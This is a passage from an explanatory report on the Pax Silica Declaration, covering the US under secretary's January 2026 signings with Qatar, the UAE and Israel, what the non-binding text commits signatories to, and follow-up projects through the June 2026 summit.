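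Helberg told Reuters that Qatar and the UAE were moving from "a hydrocarbon-centric security architecture to one focused on silicon statecraft". For decades, the United States protected the Gulf monarchies in large part because of their oil. He seems to be suggesting that data centers and supply chains will give it a new reason to do so. That may be true in the long run, but the Declaration does not oblige anyone to defend Qatar or the UAE.

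### Qatar signs on January 12

Qatar signed in Doha on Monday, January 12, not January 13 as some sources state. Qatar News Agency's *Qatar, US Sign Pax Silica Declaration to Strengthen Cooperation in Advanced Technologies*, datelined January 12, reported that the two governments had signed "today". Qatar's Ministry of Commerce and Industry's *Qatar and the United States Sign the “Pax Silica” Declaration* (2026), posted two days later, also gives the date as Monday, January 12.

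Semafor's report of the signature, *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration’s Pax Silica agreement* (2026), is time-stamped 7:54 a.m. in Washington on January 12, or 3:54 p.m. in Doha. The later date probably comes from the next morning's newspapers. For instance, *Qatar, US ink Pax Silica Declaration to enhance economic security ties* (Johnson, 2026) described on January 13 a ceremony held "yesterday".

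Ahmed bin Mohammed Al Sayed, the minister of state for foreign trade, signed for Qatar. Helberg also met the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Abdulrahman Al Thani, that day. However, the Qatari foreign ministry's statement on the meeting, *Prime Minister, Minister of Foreign Affairs Meets US Undersecretary of State* (2026), mentions only relations between the two countries and "topics of common interest".

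Helberg was more specific about what he wanted from Qatar. In his speech at the signing, he named three kinds of joint investment, according to The Peninsula's *US says Qatar to play central role in AI-era economic order* (2026):

- critical minerals in Africa and elsewhere, through vehicles such as the mining investor TechMet
- ports, transport and other logistics along new trade corridors
- data centers and more compute

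Two of the three would spend Qatari money outside Qatar. Helberg said work on them would begin immediately, but he announced no sums. Al Sayed also met Ben Black, the head of the US International Development Finance Corporation, the government agency that invests in projects abroad, to discuss joint investments.

Al Sayed instead emphasized making Qatar a regional center for AI. He pointed to the cloud computing centers that American companies had opened there and promoted a new national program, the Qatar AI Initiative. Helberg's priorities in Qatar were money and minerals. The UAE had similar AI ambitions but was much further along, so he needed it as a place to run AI as well as a source of money.

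### Saudi Arabia, still outside

Helberg reached Riyadh the same day. He met the deputy foreign minister, Waleed Al Khereiji, on Monday, according to The Peninsula's *Saudi Arabia, US discuss strengthening bilateral relations* (2026). On Tuesday he discussed AI and advanced technologies with the communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, according to the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Communications Minister Meets U.S. Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs* (2026).

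The Future Minerals Forum, a three-day conference in Riyadh that drew more than 100 countries, also opened that Tuesday, according to Arab News' *Saudi minister casts minerals as global priority as FMF draws 100+ countries* (2026). It is unclear whether Helberg attended. Audrey Robertson, the US assistant energy secretary, sought partnerships in Saudi mining there, according to Arab News' *US seeks mining partnerships with Saudi Arabia, energy official says* (2026). Minerals and capital are the obvious Saudi contributions to Pax Silica.

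Saudi Arabia's location also matters. Helberg told Reuters that officials were discussing how to modernize trade routes such as the India–Middle East–Europe Corridor, a planned sea and rail route. Its overland section would cross Saudi Arabia between the UAE and Israel, so the United States cannot build it as planned without the Saudis.

On Wednesday Helberg was in Abu Dhabi for the UAE's signature and an annual economic dialogue. The National reported that he said there that talks on Saudi membership were in the "early stages". Saudi Arabia was not among the new members that Jewish Insider listed in June, and there was still no report of a Saudi signature by late November.

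Neither side has given a clear reason why Saudi Arabia has not joined. One possible reason is that Saudi Arabia does not recognize Israel, and Helberg openly promotes the group as a route to normalization. That would make joining politically harder for the Saudi government than joining an ordinary supply-chain group. Saudi Arabia also had little to gain in chips, since Humain already had approval for as many Nvidia chips as G42 without the country having to join anything.

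### The agreements with Israel

Israel had already signed the Declaration in December. In Jerusalem on Friday, January 16, Helberg and Erez Eskel, the head of Israel's National AI Directorate, signed a separate joint statement on AI and other critical technologies. It covers research on semiconductors, space, robotics, materials and energy, and describes Israel's research system as a secure "Pax Silica node", a term it does not define. The statement creates no legal obligations and commits nobody to spend money, according to the text in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel* (2026).

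Globes' *US tech park in Negev may have nuclear power plant* describes a more ambitious plan that is not in that statement. Eskel and Helberg also signed a memorandum of understanding for an industrial park called Fort Foundry One. Israel would lease the United States 16,000 dunams (16 square kilometers) for 99 years, either in the Negev desert or near the Gaza border. The site would be about 60 percent as large as the Abu Dhabi campus. Israel would keep sovereignty, while the United States would run the park from day to day and provide most of the investment.

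American and Israeli companies would make chips and develop AI at the park, and Israel would decide on permits within 120 days. The two governments also promised that AI developed there would be free of ideological bias, a frequent theme of the Trump administration.

The discussions also covered a possible nuclear power plant. Israel has not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes a civilian reactor sensitive, so Globes suggested that the plant might operate on Israeli soil under American regulation. The memorandum refers only to "high-intensity energy infrastructure".

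This goes well beyond anything the Gulf states agreed to in January. The US government would administer the Israeli site itself, whereas G42 is building the campus in Abu Dhabi. But the memorandum is not binding either, and a large AI campus in the Negev was still being discussed as an idea in May. That month, two writers proposed one called Project Spire and cited the January 16 declaration as a possible foundation, according to The Jerusalem Post. It is unclear how their proposal relates to Fort Foundry One, though they would have had less reason to make it if construction had begun.

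No public engagements by Helberg are known for the last two days of the announced trip.

### Did it bring Israel and Qatar closer?

During the tour, Helberg said that Pax Silica "effectively fast-tracks diplomatic normalisation" by putting Israel and Qatar in one American-led framework. Explaining his reasoning to Jewish Insider in February, he said that people who do business together focus on what they agree on, and that he hoped this would lead to peace and economic integration in the region. He also said that the administration's goal was to expand the Abraham Accords, the American-brokered agreements of 2020 through which the UAE and other Arab states established relations with Israel.

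On February 24, Helberg testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the coalition had already accomplished something "that traditional diplomacy could not" and had opened "a new road toward normalization", according to the Jewish Insider article *Jacob Helberg*.

The two governments did not describe it that way. Qatar's official accounts of the signing present the Declaration as an agreement with the United States and do not mention Israel. The US–Israeli joint statement does not mention Qatar. *Signing of the U.S.-Israel Joint Statement (Pax Silica Framework)* (Helberg, 2026), the official text of Helberg's speech in Jerusalem four days after the Doha ceremony, does not mention Qatar either. He spoke at the City of David, an archaeological site in East Jerusalem. Qatar and most other governments regard East Jerusalem as occupied territory, which made the site a strange place to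 advance a reconciliation with Doha.

Israel and Qatar signed the same document a month apart, in different cities, and each dealt with the United States. Neither had to meet the other or promise it anything.

Relations between Israel and Qatar were also strained. On September 9, 2025, four months before Qatar signed, Israeli aircraft attacked Hamas figures in Doha and killed a Qatari security guard. Benjamin Netanyahu later expressed regret to the Qatari prime minister, at the Trump administration's urging. Israeli officials still distrusted Qatar for hosting Hamas. When Helberg testified in February, the two countries had no diplomatic relations, and Jewish Insider wrote that normalization "appears distant".

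Al Sayed and Eskel both attended the Washington summit in June and could easily have met there. Qatar's Ministry of Commerce and Industry lists talks between Al Sayed and officials from the UAE, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, Singapore and the United States, but none with an Israeli (*Minister of State for Foreign Trade Affairs Participates in Pax Silica Summit*, 2026). Private contacts are possible, but the public record contains no sign of the fast track.

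Earlier business contacts between Israel and Qatar did not lead to recognition. Israel opened a trade office in Doha in 1996, and Qatar closed it in 2009 because of a war in Gaza. Helberg's argument is more plausible as a modest hope that officials who attend the same meetings may eventually find something to work on together.

The UAE, by contrast, had already normalized relations with Israel. A trade agreement followed in 2023, and Helberg said he had seen the two countries continue to cooperate on technology through the war in Gaza. He told the House committee that the UAE had joined the Abraham Accords "at great political cost to itself", and cited its experience as evidence that economic and security frameworks can change relations in the region.

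But the UAE recognized Israel before it signed the trade agreement, which weakens his argument. Its experience suggests that business can outlast a war once two governments have relations, but not that business will produce those relations. The existing relations also explain why Pax Silica could move faster with the UAE. At the June summit, Helberg, Eskel and Al Hajeri held what Helberg called the first trilateral economic dialogue between the United States, Israel and the UAE.

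## What the UAE signed on January 14, 2026

Al Hajeri and Helberg signed the Pax Silica Declaration at the recently opened Zayed National Museum in Abu Dhabi. Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, attended with Thani Al Zeyoudi, the foreign trade minister, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Signs Pax Silica Declaration*.

Al Hajeri described the UAE's approach to international partnerships as "open, balanced and pragmatic" (Ghaith, 2026, *UAE formally joins Pax Silica tech alliance in boost to AI sector*). Governments often use "balanced" to mean that they intend to stay on good terms with rival powers. Helberg described a closer relationship, calling the UAE a "partner of choice" for the United States and saying he was just as confident that the United States was one for the UAE, according to UAE Preferred, a website that promotes economic ties between the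 two countries.

Trump had threatened a 25 percent tariff on countries that trade with Iran, which include the UAE. Varghese reports in *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure AI, chip supply chains* that when journalists asked whether this could affect US-UAE relations, Helberg said he was "very confident" in their strength and depth. His answer did not exempt the UAE from the tariff, and the Declaration does not mention tariffs.

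### What is in the text

The official text, in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Pax Silica Declaration* (2025), has twelve paragraphs and about 480 words. The Lithuanian government's later copy, *Pax Silica Declaration*, differs by one verb ("enhancing" investment security instead of "cooperating on" it). The UAE signed after the first copy was published and before the second, so it almost certainly accepted the same wording.

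The verbs are the best guide to how firmly each sentence commits the signatories. Nine of the 18 sentences express shared beliefs, using "recognize", "believe" or "understand". Eight more express intentions, using verbs such as "seek", "support" and "intend". Only one sentence comes close to promising a particular action.

| Paragraph | What the signatories declare | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They want prosperity, technological progress and economic security | Intention |
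| 2 | Reliable supply chains and trustworthy AI systems are essential | Belief |
| 3 | AI is reshaping the economy and will raise demand for energy, minerals and hardware | Belief |
| 4 | They want a closer partnership on investment security, infrastructure and incentives | Intention |
| 5 | They encourage partnerships at every layer of the supply chain, from AI models to energy | Intention |
| 6 | Private industry makes supply chains more secure, and companies from different members should combine their strengths | Belief, then intention |
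| 7 | They support a shared group of trusted AI developers and vendors | Intention |
| 8 | Economic security requires fewer excessive dependencies; they will try to give trusted partners access to the "full stack" | Belief, then a weak undertaking |
| 9 | Dumping and overcapacity distort markets, and cooperation is important in protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure | Belief |
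| 10 | They intend to cooperate more on security, non-market practices and investment | Intention |
| 11 | They want to build trusted networks, cables and data centers | Intention |
| 12 | They want an economic order based on trust and shared interests | Intention |

NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* printed a tougher version at the time of the launch, presenting it as the complete Declaration. It contains an extra paragraph about Trump's call for a new era of economic diplomacy, and two references to "countries or entities of concern" that are in neither government's copy. NE Global did not explain where the text came from. One phrase is garbled ("countries with countries or entities of concern"), so the text may be a draft that the State Department softened before the other governments signed. The differences give an idea of what the signatories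 could have agreed to but did not.

**Dependencies.** The signatories believe that economic security requires "reducing excessive dependencies". The tougher version uses "coercive" instead of "excessive", which would point to a supplier that uses its position as a threat. A country can depend excessively on any supplier, so the official wording could even apply to the UAE's reliance on American chips. At the Hudson Institute two weeks later, Helberg mentioned capping dependency and lowering the caps over time, but the Declaration contains no caps.

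The text does not mention co-investment or joint ventures. It refers only to the signatories looking for solutions that combine the strengths of "strategic companies" from their economies. Helberg has promoted joint ventures as part of his projects track, and NE Global expected both joint ventures and co-investment to follow. But a signatory that never enters a joint venture would not be breaking a commitment.

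**Non-market practices** are policies such as subsidizing factories until they flood the world with goods sold below cost. The signatories intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate", so each government decides what to do and may do nothing. In the tougher version, this sentence specified practices "of third countries". Without those words, it could equally cover a signatory's own subsidies.

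The signatories "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their "respective policies" to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". Each government therefore starts from its own rules. The text does not define "undue", sensitive technology or critical infrastructure, and Helberg said at Hudson that members still needed to agree on the meaning of the last two. The text also does not identify whose control would be undue. The phrase often quoted as the answer, "countries or entities of concern", comes from the tougher version.

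**Trusted networks and data centers.** The signatories "seek to build and deploy trusted information networks", which include fiber-optic cables and data centers. In the tougher version, they would deploy "only" trusted networks, free from the control of countries of concern. Deleting "only" matters more to the UAE than any other change, because without that word a country can build trusted data centers with Microsoft while other companies build untrusted ones there.

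**Access to the "full stack".** The signatories "will endeavor to provide access" for trusted partners to all the technology shaping the AI economy. This sentence is the closest to a commitment, and the one a chip buyer would care about most. But the signatories agree only to try, and the text does not define a trusted partner or say that every signatory is one.

The US government did not treat this sentence as a change to its export controls. Helberg confirmed in December that the State Department still helped review every license for advanced chips, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. The European Commission did not treat the Declaration as a guarantee of chips either. Before the EU signed, it based its expectation of advanced chips on a separate EU–US statement of August 2025 and planned to ask the United States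 to confirm that the EU would get them without export restrictions, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*.

### What the text leaves out

The Declaration has no legal force. It does not use the word "shall" and, unlike most treaties, has no provisions for ratification or entry into force. The European Commission assured EU governments that the Declaration was "not legally binding" and did not affect the EU's own export controls or investment screening. That assurance was about European law, but the UAE signed the same kind of text and kept the same freedom to apply its own rules.

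The text also contains no deadline or sum of money, and it does not name any country as a threat, beneficiary or supplier. No body checks whether members follow it, and there is no penalty if they don't. It also has no exit clause, but this is the least important omission because a government that wanted to leave could stop attending.

By January 2026, the Emirati company G42 had far stricter obligations than the UAE took on by signing the Declaration. G42 had a binding contract with Microsoft on security and customer checks, and the US Commerce Department had attached security and reporting conditions to its chip purchase. If G42 broke those conditions, the US could refuse the next license, but the Declaration gives the US no comparable remedy against the UAE.

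### A Chinese stake in an Emirati port

If a Chinese shipping company wanted to buy 20 percent of a container port in the UAE, the port would probably be critical infrastructure by any reasonable definition, but the Declaration doesn't provide one. It also has no test for when a minority stake becomes undue influence. The signatories promised at most to cooperate in enforcing their own policies, so if Emirati law allowed the sale, the UAE would have nothing to enforce.

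The UAE could therefore approve the sale without consulting or informing the United States. The text also would not require a review of existing Chinese investments.

Selling the stake without telling the United States first would still be unfriendly. The United States could reasonably cite the signatories' stated intention to cooperate on investment security when asking who the buyer was and what rights came with the shares. Helberg's example at Hudson, a port that belongs to a foreign military, is much worse than a commercial minority stake. But he gave it to explain what trusted partners should be able to rule out, and American officials might well ask how closely the shipping company was tied to the Chinese state. If they disliked the answer, they would have to apply pressure by other means, such as delaying chip licenses.

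### A Chinese cloud region in Dubai

A cloud region is a group of data centers from which a company serves customers in one part of the world. If a Chinese company wanted to open one in Dubai, the sentence about trusted networks would apply. The UAE could point to the campus in Abu Dhabi, where American companies are partners, and truthfully say that it was building trusted data centers. The official text does not prohibit it from building others.

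If the text had included the word "only" and the reference to countries of concern, the same project would have contradicted an aim the UAE had endorsed. The tougher version would still not have been binding, but the Americans would have had much stronger grounds for complaint.

American export law would restrict this project far more than the Declaration would. The 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers also applies in the UAE. The Chinese company could open its region with Chinese processors or with ordinary servers not covered by the controls. It would need a license to use Nvidia's best products, as it would have before January 14.

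The Declaration also does not require the UAE to keep its own ministries or companies from becoming customers. The United States might make that a condition of a later chip sale, as it did when it pressed G42 to remove its Huawei equipment. It would then be bargaining over licenses and could cite the Declaration in support.

### Three accounts of the benefits

The State Department's press release, which UAE Preferred reproduces, called the UAE "an indispensable partner". It said the two governments had affirmed a commitment to "multilayered partnerships" and would explore flagship projects in areas including 6G, data centers, logistics, minerals and energy. The release mentioned only exploring projects, but EnterpriseAM interpreted this as a UAE commitment to joint projects. EnterpriseAM also expected closer coordination on approvals and clearer rules for hosting advanced chips. Those predictions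 may be sensible, but the Declaration does not mention approvals.

The release also differs from the Declaration by listing "compute and data centers" among the areas for partnership instead of "compute and semiconductors". The change may have mattered in Abu Dhabi. UAE Preferred put semiconductor fabrication back into its own summary of the benefits. The UAE had wanted a TSMC factory in 2025 but failed to get American approval, so the omission could be deliberate. The State Department could also have just listed what the UAE was already good at.

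The ambassador claimed less in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (Al Otaiba, 2026). He said that Pax Silica "reinforces the UAE–US technology partnership" and helps ensure that AI develops responsibly, with strong safeguards and shared standards, but he did not mention chips or faster approvals. His statement is mostly compatible with the Declaration, except that the Declaration contains no standards, so members would have to write them later.

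Al Hajeri, who made the most specific claims, told The National that as a trusted partner the UAE could fast-track investments through CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. He also said that membership brought "seats on the table", joint investments, and access to technology that many other countries lack, though "in a very structured way".

The last of these is a fair description if "structured" means licensed. The UAE does have a seat at the table too, but it had attended the December summit without signing, and Canada and Taiwan also take part without having signed. Signing gave the UAE a firmer position in talks it had already joined. Those talks could become valuable, since Helberg said at Hudson that they included preferential access to markets, and to minerals in particular. He also said the United States was "involved in everything" for the time being, so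 members probably won't set the agenda.

### Would Emirati investments get faster approval?

The claim about CFIUS is the most doubtful. The committee reviews foreign investments in American businesses for national security risks and may block them or impose conditions. A faster review would be valuable to Emirati funds that want to buy into American AI companies and data centers. But the Declaration does not mention CFIUS, and it refers to investment only in the phrase "investment security", which is a reason to review deals more carefully.

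Al Hajeri was probably thinking of the Known Investor Program, the fast track that the Treasury announced in May 2025, seven months before Pax Silica existed. The Treasury piloted it in the second half of that year, according to the law firm Pillsbury. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) reports that the pilot was confidential and used a sample of frequent CFIUS filers. It is therefore unclear whether any Emirati fund took part.

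The Known Investor Program was still a proposal when the Treasury asked for public comments on February 9, 2026, almost four weeks after the ceremony, according to Sidley's *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal* (2026). The request contained the first published criteria for joining. The criteria concern the investor's own history and connections and are not formally limited to particular countries, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026).

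To qualify, an investor would need to have submitted at least three separate transactions to CFIUS in the past three years, and the committee would need to have finished reviewing at least one of them. The investor would also have to expect another filing within 12 months, according to PolicyRisk. These are among 15 criteria, which also cover relationships with China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). Sidley quotes the Treasury as wanting investors to show "verifiable distance" from those countries.

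An Emirati fund that invests often in the United States could therefore qualify, and one with large Chinese holdings could fail, whether or not the UAE had signed the Declaration. Chinese holdings are a practical problem for Abu Dhabi, where the same few people oversee several state investors and Lunate reportedly took over G42's China fund. Even if a fund were admitted, the Treasury would not guarantee the outcome of any review or waive the duty to file.

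Being a trusted partner might still help in a close case, because the State Department is a member of CFIUS and could support an investor from a friendly country. That support would depend on goodwill, though Al Hajeri described it as an entitlement.

### The Economic Policy Dialogue of January 15

Al Hajeri and Helberg co-chaired the eleventh round of the two countries' Economic Policy Dialogue the next day. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on the Eleventh U.S.-UAE Economic Policy Dialogue* (2026) mentions the Known Investor pilot in its paragraph on financial cooperation but does not connect it with Pax Silica. It also credits the AI Acceleration Partnership of May 2025, rather than the Declaration, with creating a way for American companies to export advanced chips to the UAE.

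In the statement, the officials "reiterated" the UAE's commitment to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, so the pledge was not a result of signing. It averages $140 billion a year, more than three and a half times the $38 billion of non-oil trade between the two countries in 2024. The statement does not include a schedule or a list of investments, and it is hard to judge from the text how much of the money would be new.

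Minerals were a more direct link to Pax Silica. The two sides discussed coordinating their investments in third countries, which suits the UAE because it has money to put into mines and refineries abroad. Around the same time, Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company signed an agreement with the US International Development Finance Corporation to invest in minerals, logistics and other sectors in emerging markets, EnterpriseAM reported. Neither disclosed an amount. The agreement fits the Declaration's aims, but EnterpriseAM did not report that it depended on the UAE's signature. Helberg also invited the UAE to a ministerial meeting on critical minerals in Washington on February 4.

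The officials repeated their support for the India–Middle East–Europe Corridor, particularly for more port and rail capacity. They agreed to look for ways to work on energy, minerals and water with India and Israel, the other two members of the I2U2 group. The corridor would make it matter more who owns an Emirati port, because the United States would rely on that port for its own trade route.

One day after the signing, Helberg and Al Hajeri also discussed how to "operationalize" the Declaration. The statement does not name a first project under Pax Silica or set a date for choosing one.

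### Does a non-binding declaration change anything?

Many analysts were skeptical of Pax Silica. The Elcano Royal Institute called it "a non-binding declaration of intent" and pointed out that it neither creates nor removes any of the agreements, between states or with their companies, that matter in chip diplomacy. Christopher Cytera, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, found the commitments vague and the criteria for joining unclear. He cited Pablo Chavez, of the Center for a New American Security, who criticized the United States for asking partners to coordinate their controls while making an exception for itself by deciding to sell H200 chips to China for a 25 percent fee.

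ORF America thought the United States should offer money and commitments of its own instead of expecting "one-way supplication". Among other things, it suggested that the Defense Department sign a 20-year contract to buy the output of a partner's mineral plant. Such a contract could help a company get a bank loan, which nothing in the Declaration would do.

Supporters say a loose arrangement can still be useful. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean acknowledges complaints that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centered on the United States, but considers it the best-placed group of its kind. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* identifies two advantages over earlier efforts, a membership chosen for what each country can contribute and a more transactional attitude to sharing advanced AI. Despite its doubts, Elcano thinks the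 political message is real. It expects the United States to put allies ahead of mere customers if supplies are disrupted, and counts the UAE among the countries that earned a place by moving away from China.

The skeptics are right that the Declaration isn't legally binding, and most of the benefits people attributed to signing it came from elsewhere. But it does create expectations, which probably constrain the UAE more than a member like Japan, because the UAE has much less to bargain with in chips. If Abu Dhabi sold a port stake to a Chinese company, American officials could remind it of what it had signed while reviewing its next license application.

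The argument that Pax Silica opens channels is weaker for the UAE, which had already held ten rounds of the economic dialogue with the United States. The AI Acceleration Partnership also provided for its own working group. The new channels were mainly to the other members. Al Hajeri told The National that an AI investment deal with South Korea was coming "very soon". South Korea makes advanced memory chips, which the UAE cannot make.

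## Putting the Declaration into practice, February to June 2026

The first agreement after the signing was about minerals. On February 4, three weeks after the ceremony in Abu Dhabi, the State Department hosted 55 foreign delegations in Washington for its first Critical Minerals Ministerial, according to CSIS's *Critical Minerals Ministerial Introduces New International Cooperation Strategy*. Helberg had invited Al Hajeri to the meeting in January, but Mohamed Alsuwaidi, the UAE's investment minister, signed the framework with Helberg on mining and processing critical minerals and rare earths.

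### The minerals framework of February 4

The framework is more specific than the Declaration, which has no deadline. The two governments intend to choose priority projects together and support them with loans, guarantees, insurance and equity, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE and United States Sign Framework to Strengthen Secure Supply* (2026). They can also use offtake agreements, in which a buyer agrees in advance to buy what a mine or refinery produces. They meant to "take steps to provide financing" for projects in each country within six months, by early August, although almost anything could count as a step.

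Under one provision of the framework, the two governments agreed to cooperate on closer national security reviews of asset sales. American officials could cite it if a Chinese company bid for an Emirati refinery. It would not settle a dispute over a port, because the framework deals with minerals.

Pax Silica probably helped bring the UAE into the talks, but the UAE did not need membership to get the agreement. CSIS counts 13 bilateral frameworks and memoranda signed that week, when Pax Silica had eight members besides the United States. Unless some countries signed more than one, at least five were with governments outside the coalition. Helberg linked the Emirati framework to the $1.4 trillion investment pledge, which predates Pax Silica.

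At the same meeting, the United States launched the Forum on Resource Geostrategic Engagement (FORGE) to stop any one country from using mineral supplies as leverage. The National (2026) reported that, according to Washington, the forum builds on Pax Silica. Delegates also discussed a preferential trading bloc and price floors, which are minimum prices meant to keep a flood of cheap material from bankrupting new mines.

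Only a week earlier, Helberg had presented preferential access to mineral markets as a benefit of Pax Silica. If the bloc takes shape separately, a country could get that benefit without signing the Declaration. The Atlantic Council thinks the separation is a mistake. It argues that Pax Silica's members still depend on outsiders for ore, and that the coalition should have its own fund to build refineries in the countries that mine the ore.

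It is unclear whether the UAE and the United States met their August deadline. After the June summit, Bean was still calling for "specific critical mineral offtake agreements" as a way for Pax Silica to earn credibility.

### A "concierge" for AI hardware

On February 19, the State Department began a pilot "concierge" service for Pax Silica signatories. About 270 American diplomatic posts would help governments and companies buy American AI products, according to *State Department Launches AI Export 'Concierge' Pilot for Pax Silica Partners* (Edwards, 2026). The products include hardware, software, and power and cooling equipment.

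Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration targets $4 trillion Pax Silica investment fund for semiconductors* describes the concierge service as a way to fast-track allied governments' purchases of AI chips, which somewhat overstates its role. The department offered logistical help and advice, which can save a first-time buyer months of finding suppliers and preparing paperwork, but BIS still decided on the export license. G42 already had Microsoft as a partner and an approval from November, so it needed the service less than a newcomer like the Philippines would.

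The service also aims to promote "cryptographic verification", which is a way for a chip to prove what it is to someone who cannot inspect it. *Silicon-Level Sovereignty* (2026) describes the underlying method, remote attestation, as replacing assumptions about a machine's software with proof from its hardware. In a typical version:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip that nobody can read out, and publishes a matching public key.
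2. The person checking sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software that controls it, then signs the fingerprint and the number with its secret key.
4. The checker uses the public key to confirm the signature, and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved software.

The random number prevents cheating with a recorded answer. If everything matches, the checker knows that a genuine chip is running approved software at that moment.

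In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple argue that such checks can build trust and limit misuse without exposing the customer's private data. The checks would make it easier for the United States to sell chips to countries it only partly trusts. But attestation alone does not establish where a chip is, since the reply could come from anywhere. It also does not identify who is renting the chip, so operators still need to check their customers.

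G42 proposed a more ambitious system the same month. It would give American partners continuous information on the location, control and authorized use of US chips, instead of periodic audits, according to Middle East AI News. G42 based it on the Regulated Technology Environment from the 2025 chip deal and pitched it as a model for other Pax Silica members.

G42 already needed monitoring because it had accepted security obligations long before Pax Silica. The coalition gave it a chance to turn its own compliance into a standard for others. That would be useful to a company that American officials once suspected of passing technology to China.

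A smaller program announced at the same time favored members more clearly. The State Department offered up to $200 million to spread AI-ready smartphones in the Indo-Pacific and said it would favor manufacturers headquartered in Pax Silica countries. This suits South Korea, where Samsung is based, much better than the UAE.

### The investment consortium

Helberg announced a Pax Silica investment consortium on March 23. The United States would contribute $250 million and administer the fund, according to Transport Topics' *US Plans $250 Million Stake in Global Supply Chain Fund*. The founding investors were Mubadala, Japan's SoftBank and Singapore's state investor Temasek. Sovereign wealth funds from Qatar and Sweden were also to take part. Rai lists mineral processing plants, railways and highways among the intended projects.

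Pax Silica deserves the credit for the consortium. Every investor comes from a country that had signed the Declaration, Sweden only six days earlier. But joining the consortium committed them to little. It is voluntary, according to E&E News' *Trump, global investors launch mineral, energy consortium*. EnterpriseAM and Rai both noted that Mubadala's contribution was undisclosed, so it is unclear whether Mubadala promised new money or relabeled part of the $1.4 trillion.

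Reports conflict on how much the consortium aims to raise. E&E News cites a New York Times report that gives the target as $1 trillion, while Tom's Hardware attributes a figure of $4 trillion to the same newspaper. Four trillion dollars would be two and a half times the previous year's global foreign direct investment, and the American contribution would be 0.00625 percent of that target. The $1 trillion figure may come from confusing the investors' assets with their planned spending, since Helberg said that SoftBank, Temasek and Mubadala together manage more than $1 trillion.

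Even the $250 million was tentative. On March 26 the State Department said it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate" the sum from foreign assistance, according to LatestLY. On July 1 the US State Department (2026) published a call for proposals under the Pax Fund for a "Silicon Highway", a system to verify cargo and speed it through customs. It later told applicants that $50 million was available for the whole project, a fifth of the planned $250 million. (Bean's figure of $50 billion is evidently a slip.) Officials were still answering applicants' questions on August 7, so they had presumably not paid a contractor by then. No payment by Mubadala is publicly known either.

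Helberg also planned to host a US–UAE working group on AI, part of the May 2025 AI Acceleration Partnership, in the week of the March announcement. He said the Iran war had made the group's work "even more meaningful", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*.

### South Korea and the other members

At the signing in January, Al Hajeri said an AI investment deal with South Korea was coming "very soon". Most of what is known about the two countries' cooperation predates the signing. On November 18, 2025, South Korean president Lee Jae Myung met the UAE's president in Abu Dhabi and agreed to help build computing power and energy infrastructure for Stargate UAE, according to The Standard's *South Korea agrees to join UAE's Stargate AI data centre project*. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea and UAE to Jointly Pursue 'UAE Stargate Project' and More* put the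 initial investment in the project at about 30 trillion won, or roughly $20 billion.

The two governments signed seven memoranda that day, according to Middle East AI News' *Seoul targets $35 billion in UAE AI, defence deals*. The signing came more than three weeks before the first Pax Silica summit and eight weeks before the UAE joined, so the coalition cannot have caused the memoranda.

Al Hajeri apparently had a further agreement in mind. EnterpriseAM described a broader AI investment framework as still "in the works" in early 2026. On May 13 the Emirati investment ministry took a delegation to a forum on AI and semiconductors in Seoul, according to Aletihad's *Ministry of Investment participates in Korea-UAE AI, semiconductor investment forum* (2026). It is unclear whether the two governments signed the deal he promised.

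Digital Watch's *Republic of Korea and UAE deepen AI and semiconductor partnership* links the forum to an earlier Emirati pledge to invest $30 billion in South Korea. It dates the pledge to a visit by President Yoon Suk Yeol in 2025, but the visit was in January 2023, almost three years before Pax Silica. The partnership makes sense even without the coalition, because South Korea wants capital and the UAE wants South Korean memory chips.

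The UAE mostly held talks with other members. In June its delegation met officials from the European Union and ten countries, including South Korea, India, Israel and Qatar, to "explore prospects of cooperation", according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). The ministry announced no contracts. It is fair to credit Pax Silica with these meetings, since a small delegation would otherwise have needed months of travel to hold them.

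### The second summit, June 25–26

The meetings took place around the second Pax Silica Summit, at the US Institute of Peace in Washington. Al Hajeri led the Emirati delegation with Omran Sharaf, the assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology. G42, Core42, MGX and the UAE's Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority also attended.

The regulator's presence made sense because the Declaration covers mobile networks and cables as well as data centers. However, the ministry's account mentions no new promise about who may supply Emirati networks.

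Jawaher Almheiri, the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, wrote about the week afterward in *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (2026). She lists the achievements of the wider partnership, including the arrival of American chips in May and a $375 million US award to Mubadala-backed GlobalFoundries for a quantum-computing foundry, and adds, "None of this is new." She meant this as praise for a decade of preparation, but it is also true that Pax Silica does not deserve credit for those results.

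The State Department listed ten new signatories, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). With the 14 earlier members and Italy, which signed in July, they bring the total to 25, the number ITIF counted in August.

Helberg also announced several projects:

- **PaxPass** is meant to speed AI-related goods through ports with pre-approved processing, cargo verification and automated risk assessment. It starts in Panama and is the project behind the $50 million call for proposals.
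- **The Foundry School**, run with Stanford University, is to train engineers and manufacturing leaders from member countries.
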